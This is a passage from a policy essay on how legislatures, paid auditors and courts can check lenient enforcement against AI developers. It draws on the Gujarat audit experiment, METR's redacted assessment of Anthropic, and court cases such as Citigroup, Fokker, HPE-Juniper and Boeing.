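Congress might try to avoid this by having judges appoint the inspector. In 1988 the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the removal of an independent prosecutor appointed by judges, and *Slaughter* left open how freely the president can remove such lower-ranking officers. But the majority's reasoning in *Slaughter* makes the 1988 decision look vulnerable. The Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors on the same day as *Slaughter*, but it relied on the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

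### Inspectors who answer to a legislature

Congress has more freedom when the inspector works for Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The main example is the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove that person from office.

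The GAO can demand an agency's records and publish what it finds, so it could expose the letter in the skipped test example. It usually cannot demand a private company's records, with exceptions such as some federal contracts. Congress could not give the GAO the power to penalize developers, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove, such as the GAO's head, may not carry out the laws.

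An administration can also refuse to cooperate. In 2002 a judge dismissed a suit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Congress confirmed in 2017 that the GAO has the right to sue for records. In 2025 the GAO concluded several times that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money that Congress had told it to spend, and the White House budget office rejected those conclusions.

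A state could use the same model to watch its attorney general. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The California State Auditor can examine how well state agencies carry out their duties, usually at the request of a legislative committee. If the attorney general quietly ignored breaches of SB 53, the auditor could report it, but the legislature would have to decide what to do next.

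### Auditors whom the company hires

All these inspectors mainly examine the government. The public may have to rely on private auditors to learn what happened inside a developer. The White House Accord relies on them, and Illinois will from 2028.

Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence means or how to deal with conflicts of interest. An auditor could help to design a developer's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its report. Desai proposes that auditors meet minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, obtain accreditation. She would gain from this, because she runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits. She is right about the gap, but it is less clear whether qualifications would fill it, because the auditors in the best experiment on the subject already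 had them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a science or engineering degree and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports.

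*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system it studied was largely corrupt. A factory could buy an audit for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggested that some auditors never took them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 as they were. The new system changed four things:

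- **Choice.** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

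Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the reports of both groups of auditors with independent measurements.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

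Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust. The back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors had mostly invented numbers slightly below the limit, which would look less suspicious than very low ones.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

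Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. The researchers could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them all together. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

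The experiment depended on a regulator that was willing to punish. In the year before the experiment began, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the factories. The owners presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. If the regulator had promised to ignore those reports, the auditors might have told the truth without reducing pollution. An honest audit of an AI developer would have the same problem if it went only to an agency that had agreed not to enforce the rules.

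### METR at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an unusually detailed outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

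The public can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it didn't want to help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. Redactions hardly affected the conclusions of METR's earlier study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

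The arrangement resembled the new system in Gujarat in some ways but not others:

| | New system in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | A lottery | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who paid | A central fund | Not Anthropic, though it supplied free use of its models |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Engineering colleges | No independent body with the same evidence |
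| Who saw the full findings | The regulator | METR and Anthropic |

METR took no payment, so it did not face the same temptation as an auditor who wants to be rehired. But it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A developer that can limit what an auditor examines could avoid questions about a skipped test by removing that subject from the audit.

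One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to restrain it, citing METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

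METR has nevertheless published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, it found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. The public learned that the two versions differed only because an outsider could read both.

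Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms are an improvement. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the regulators who work inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot make them leave.

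### Making AI audits harder to corrupt

A legislature could apply the Gujarat system to AI by charging developers a fee, putting the money in a fund and choosing auditors by lottery. The lottery would also stop an administration from choosing a lenient auditor for a company it favored. The system would work poorly at first, because few organizations can judge a test for cyberattacks and many of them already work with the developers.

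Back-checks would also need stronger consequences than in Gujarat. Suppose an auditing firm expects $30 million in future profits and would lose them if a back-check exposed a false report. With a 20 percent chance of a back-check, lying costs the firm $6 million on average. A developer that saves $100 million by skipping a test could cover that cost with a consulting contract. Even if someone checked every report, the firm would lose only $30 million, which the developer could still cover. The law would therefore also have to penalize the developer, for example by banning the release of any model whose audit had failed a back-check.

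The full report should go to someone who has not agreed to ignore the breach. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence the public could not see. A law could make this routine by requiring auditors to send unredacted reports to a congressional committee and to state attorneys general, under rules that protect trade secrets. If a report showed that a developer had skipped its cyberattack test, a state could investigate without waiting for a leak.

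## Courts that review deals between the government and a company

An agency that finds it hard to ignore a damning audit can sue the developer and settle the same day for a small payment. The developer might prefer this to a letter promising no action, because a later president may be able to withdraw the letter, while the government normally can't sue again over claims it has settled. A settlement may also block other people's suits, which is why Laidlaw asked South Carolina to sue it.

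Even when others can still sue, a settlement leaves them with less evidence. If the government wins an antitrust trial, the company's customers can use the judgment as evidence in their own cases, but they can't use a settlement reached before anyone testifies.

### Which deals need a judge

The government and a company can end most civil cases without asking a judge. They need a judge's approval for a consent decree, because it is a court order and a company that breaks it is in contempt of court.

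In criminal cases, prosecutors can offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but promise to drop it after a few years if the company pays a penalty and keeps to the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they usually file no charge.

| Deal | What the judge decides |
|---|---|
| Private settlement, or a promise not to sue | Nothing |
| Consent decree | Whether to make the terms a court order |
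| Antitrust consent decree | Whether the terms serve the public interest, after 60 days of public comment |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Whether to pause the deadline for a trial |
| Non-prosecution agreement | Nothing, unless prosecutors have already filed a charge and need permission to drop it |

### *SEC v. Citigroup*

In October 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a billion-dollar fund. The bank had told them that an independent adviser picked the fund's assets. According to the SEC, Citigroup had filled the fund with dubious assets and then bet against them. Citigroup made about $160 million, and investors lost more than $700 million. On the day it sued, the SEC filed a proposed consent decree under which Citigroup would pay $285 million without admitting the allegations.

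Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the SEC's settlement with Citigroup. He said he had no established facts by which to judge it. He also objected that the SEC had charged only negligence although its allegations suggested fraud. He called the deal's $95 million penalty "pocket change" for a company of Citigroup's size.

The SEC and Citigroup both appealed, and in 2014 the Second Circuit ruled that Rakoff had demanded too much. The court said a judge should check that a decree is lawful and clear, resolves the claims in the complaint, and is not tainted by collusion or corruption. A decree that includes an injunction must also not harm the public interest, but the SEC's view of that interest deserves significant deference. Judge Rosemary Pooler wrote that trials are mainly about the truth, whereas consent decrees are "primarily about pragmatism", as quoted by Courthouse News. Settling would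 save the SEC little if it had to prove its allegations first.

Rakoff approved the decree under protest that August. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (Rakoff, 2014), he pointed out that the appeals court had not explained how a judge could suspect collusion from a short record that the parties had submitted jointly. He also noted that the appeals court had invited the SEC to avoid judges by using its own administrative process.

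The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.*, argued that a judge should defer to the agency but still compare the penalty with the company's gains and the investors' losses, discounted by the agency's chance of winning at trial. It added that a lenient settlement may be the only evidence of collusion a judge ever sees. But the comparison depends heavily on the odds. Citigroup's total payment looks low beside losses of $700 million, yet it would be about right if the SEC had a 40 percent chance of winning, since 40 percent of $700 million is $280 million. A judge would have to estimate that chance from what the two parties choose to say, and both want the settlement approved.

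### *United States v. Fokker Services*

Judges have even less power over deferred prosecutions. In 2010 Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, told American officials that it had sold aircraft parts to Iran, Sudan and Burma in breach of US sanctions. In 2014 it agreed to pay $21 million, roughly its revenue from the sales, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the agreement's terms for 18 months. Judge Richard Leon rejected the agreement as far too lenient, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals.

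The federal appeals court in Washington overturned his decision in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016). The Speedy Trial Act requires a judge's approval to pause the deadline for a trial. The court held that a judge may use this power to check that the agreement is meant to let the company show good conduct, not to evade the deadline, but may not second-guess the charges or the terms.

The court read the rule on dropping charges almost as narrowly. It said the rule exists mainly to protect defendants from prosecutors who keep dropping and refiling charges. This reading gives the public little protection when the defendant wants the charge dropped. Fokker had at least reported itself, so prosecutors had an honest reason to be lenient.

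### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In the Tunney Act of 1974, Congress told judges to examine antitrust settlements more closely. It was responding to a 1971 settlement in which the Nixon administration let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company it had bought. Critics later alleged that ITT had offered to help finance the 1972 Republican convention in return. Under the act, the Justice Department must publish a proposed antitrust decree, describe the alternatives it considered and answer public comments. The company must disclose its contacts with officials about the deal, except those between its trial lawyers and the department.

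In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. The department settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. After news reports that lobbyists had bypassed the department's antitrust lawyers, the attorneys general of 12 states and the District of Columbia asked to join the court's review of the settlement. Judge P. Casey Pitts allowed them to join, and they spent almost three months gathering documents and testimony.

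According to *United States of America v. Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Justice Department's antitrust staff had insisted that the merged company sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE, which had hired three lobbyists with ties to the administration, appealed to the department's leaders and got much weaker terms. HPE would sell a product line with about 0.1 percent of the market and license some of Juniper's software to another company. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official, testified that the head of his division told him a lobbyist had threatened to destroy her job if she didn't approve a settlement. The department fired Alford and a colleague in July 2025, and the division's head resigned the following February.

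The attorneys general also showed that both parties had broken the Tunney Act. HPE had not disclosed its talks with intelligence and defense officials. The department had told the public that the only alternative it considered was a trial, when it had proposed a much larger sale.

In March 2026 Pitts said the planned sale might have been designed to "create the appearance" of a remedy, according to *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete* (Cooney, 2026). He still approved the settlement on August 12. He held that he could not reject a decree solely because of how the parties had negotiated it, and that he had to compare it with what would happen if he refused. The department might lose at trial, because the merged company would have about 27 percent of the market and courts generally presume a merger illegal at 30 percent. It might also drop the case, which it could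 do without his approval. Either way there would be no conditions on the merger, which would be worse than having weak ones.

Pitts excused the missing disclosures because the states had since uncovered the facts. That reasoning gives a company little incentive to be candid, because a judge who follows it will either never learn of an omission or excuse it once someone else has found it.

Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reported that legal experts were asking whether the act still had any practical effect. The law professor Shubha Ghosh saw evidence of its "continued viability" (Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*). The act exposed the lobbying but didn't change the outcome. The decree does not bar other suits, so the states can still challenge the merger themselves. However, Pitts refused in January to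 halt the integration during his review, and the states would be trying to separate companies that have been combining for more than a year. Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* describes states taking on other mergers independently, including Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery.

### The Boeing prosecution

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Eleven months earlier, the department had told a representative of crash victims' families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, a statement it later blamed on a miscommunication. Judge Reed O'Connor found in 2023 that the department had violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act by not consulting the families, but held that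 he had no power to change the agreement. The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court, said it was too early to step in.

In May 2024 the department announced that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. A judge can refuse a plea bargain, and O'Connor refused this one in December, objecting mainly to how the parties planned to choose an independent monitor.

O'Connor had less say over the next deal, a non-prosecution agreement that the department and Boeing signed in May 2025. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and choose its own compliance consultant, with no independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. Some of the families asked O'Connor not to dismiss the charge and to appoint a special prosecutor. According to the Spanish blogger Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, he dismissed the charge on November 6, although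 he disagreed with doing so.

The families lost again on March 31, 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from it. They found that the department had consulted the families adequately about the second agreement. They also held that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself.

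The families' lawyer complained that the Fifth Circuit had first called the challenge premature and then ruled that it came too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). In September a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates was about to start making payments, which would average about $1.28 million for each person killed (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026). Some of the families had not opposed the agreement, and a trial might have ended in an acquittal.

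### Finding someone to argue against the deal

When the government and the company both want a deal approved, the judge hears only one side unless someone else objects. The states in the HPE case could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which is how the lobbying became public. The victims' rights law gave the Boeing families a right to speak but no comparable power to investigate.

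The states had no right to take part either. The Tunney Act lets a judge admit outsiders and hear witnesses but doesn't require it, and Pitts admitted the states because he thought they would help him. A Justice Department official called their effort a "politically motivated charade" by Democratic attorneys general and said no customer had objected to the settlement (MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026)). A deal that attorneys general from both political parties liked might have had no opponent.

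If nobody volunteers, a court can appoint a lawyer to argue the other side. The appeals courts did this in *Citigroup* and *Fokker* because neither party would defend the trial judge's decision. Judge Dale Ho did it in February 2025, when the Justice Department asked to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, partly so he could help with immigration enforcement. The department wanted to keep the option of charging him again. The appointed lawyer, Paul Clement, advised Ho to end the case permanently so nobody could use the threat of new charges to control the mayor. Ho did so in April, writing that the request "smacks of a bargain". The department and Adams denied making one.

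An appointed lawyer usually works from the papers the parties have filed. The lawyer may be able to expose a weak argument from those papers, but probably would not have discovered HPE's undisclosed meetings.

### When nobody has filed a case

In the skipped test example, the agency sends a letter and never sues, so no judge has anything to review. Stricter review of settlements could make such letters more common, because an agency could avoid that review by staying out of court. Boeing and the department similarly moved to a deal with less judicial control after O'Connor rejected their plea bargain.

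A legislature could respond by providing that no promise to a developer binds a later administration unless a judge has approved it after public notice. The agency could still send its letter, but the developer could be sued until the time limit for a suit ran out. To get lasting protection, the developer would need the agency to file a public complaint describing the missing test, which would alert state attorneys general and the public. The judge could then refuse to approve the deal until the parties agreed that the developer would run the test and withhold the model in the meantime.

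The judge would also need a better alternative to a weak deal than Pitts had. Suppose the agency sues and settles for $10 million, when a trial would offer a 60 percent chance of winning $100 million, or $60 million on average. If there is a 90 percent chance that the agency would drop the case after the judge refused the deal, the expected recovery from refusing is only 0.1 × $60 million = $6 million, so the judge does better to approve. If a state attorney general or a relator could take over the case and was certain to, the expected recovery would be the full $60 million.

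### The separation of powers

The main objection to stronger review is that enforcing federal law is the president's job, which includes deciding when to end a case. A judge who rejects a settlement as too lenient is in effect telling the executive to seek tougher terms. The court in *Fokker* relied on this reasoning, which also makes courts reluctant to review a refusal to enforce.

Pitts answered part of this objection in the HPE case. He wrote that the executive may choose whether to prosecute, but it has no authority to issue court orders. When it asks for one, the judge is using the court's own power and has to decide independently whether to issue it. A refusal denies the parties the extra force of a court order, but it doesn't require anyone to go to trial.

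This is a convincing argument for reviewing consent decrees, and it would also support requiring a judge's approval before a promise could bind later administrations. It does not justify reviewing a letter or an ordinary non-prosecution agreement, where the government asks the court for nothing. Letting a private person take over a federal case would also raise the same constitutional objections as relators and citizen suits. State law largely avoids this problem, so California could probably require a judge to hear objections before its attorney general settled a case under SB 53.
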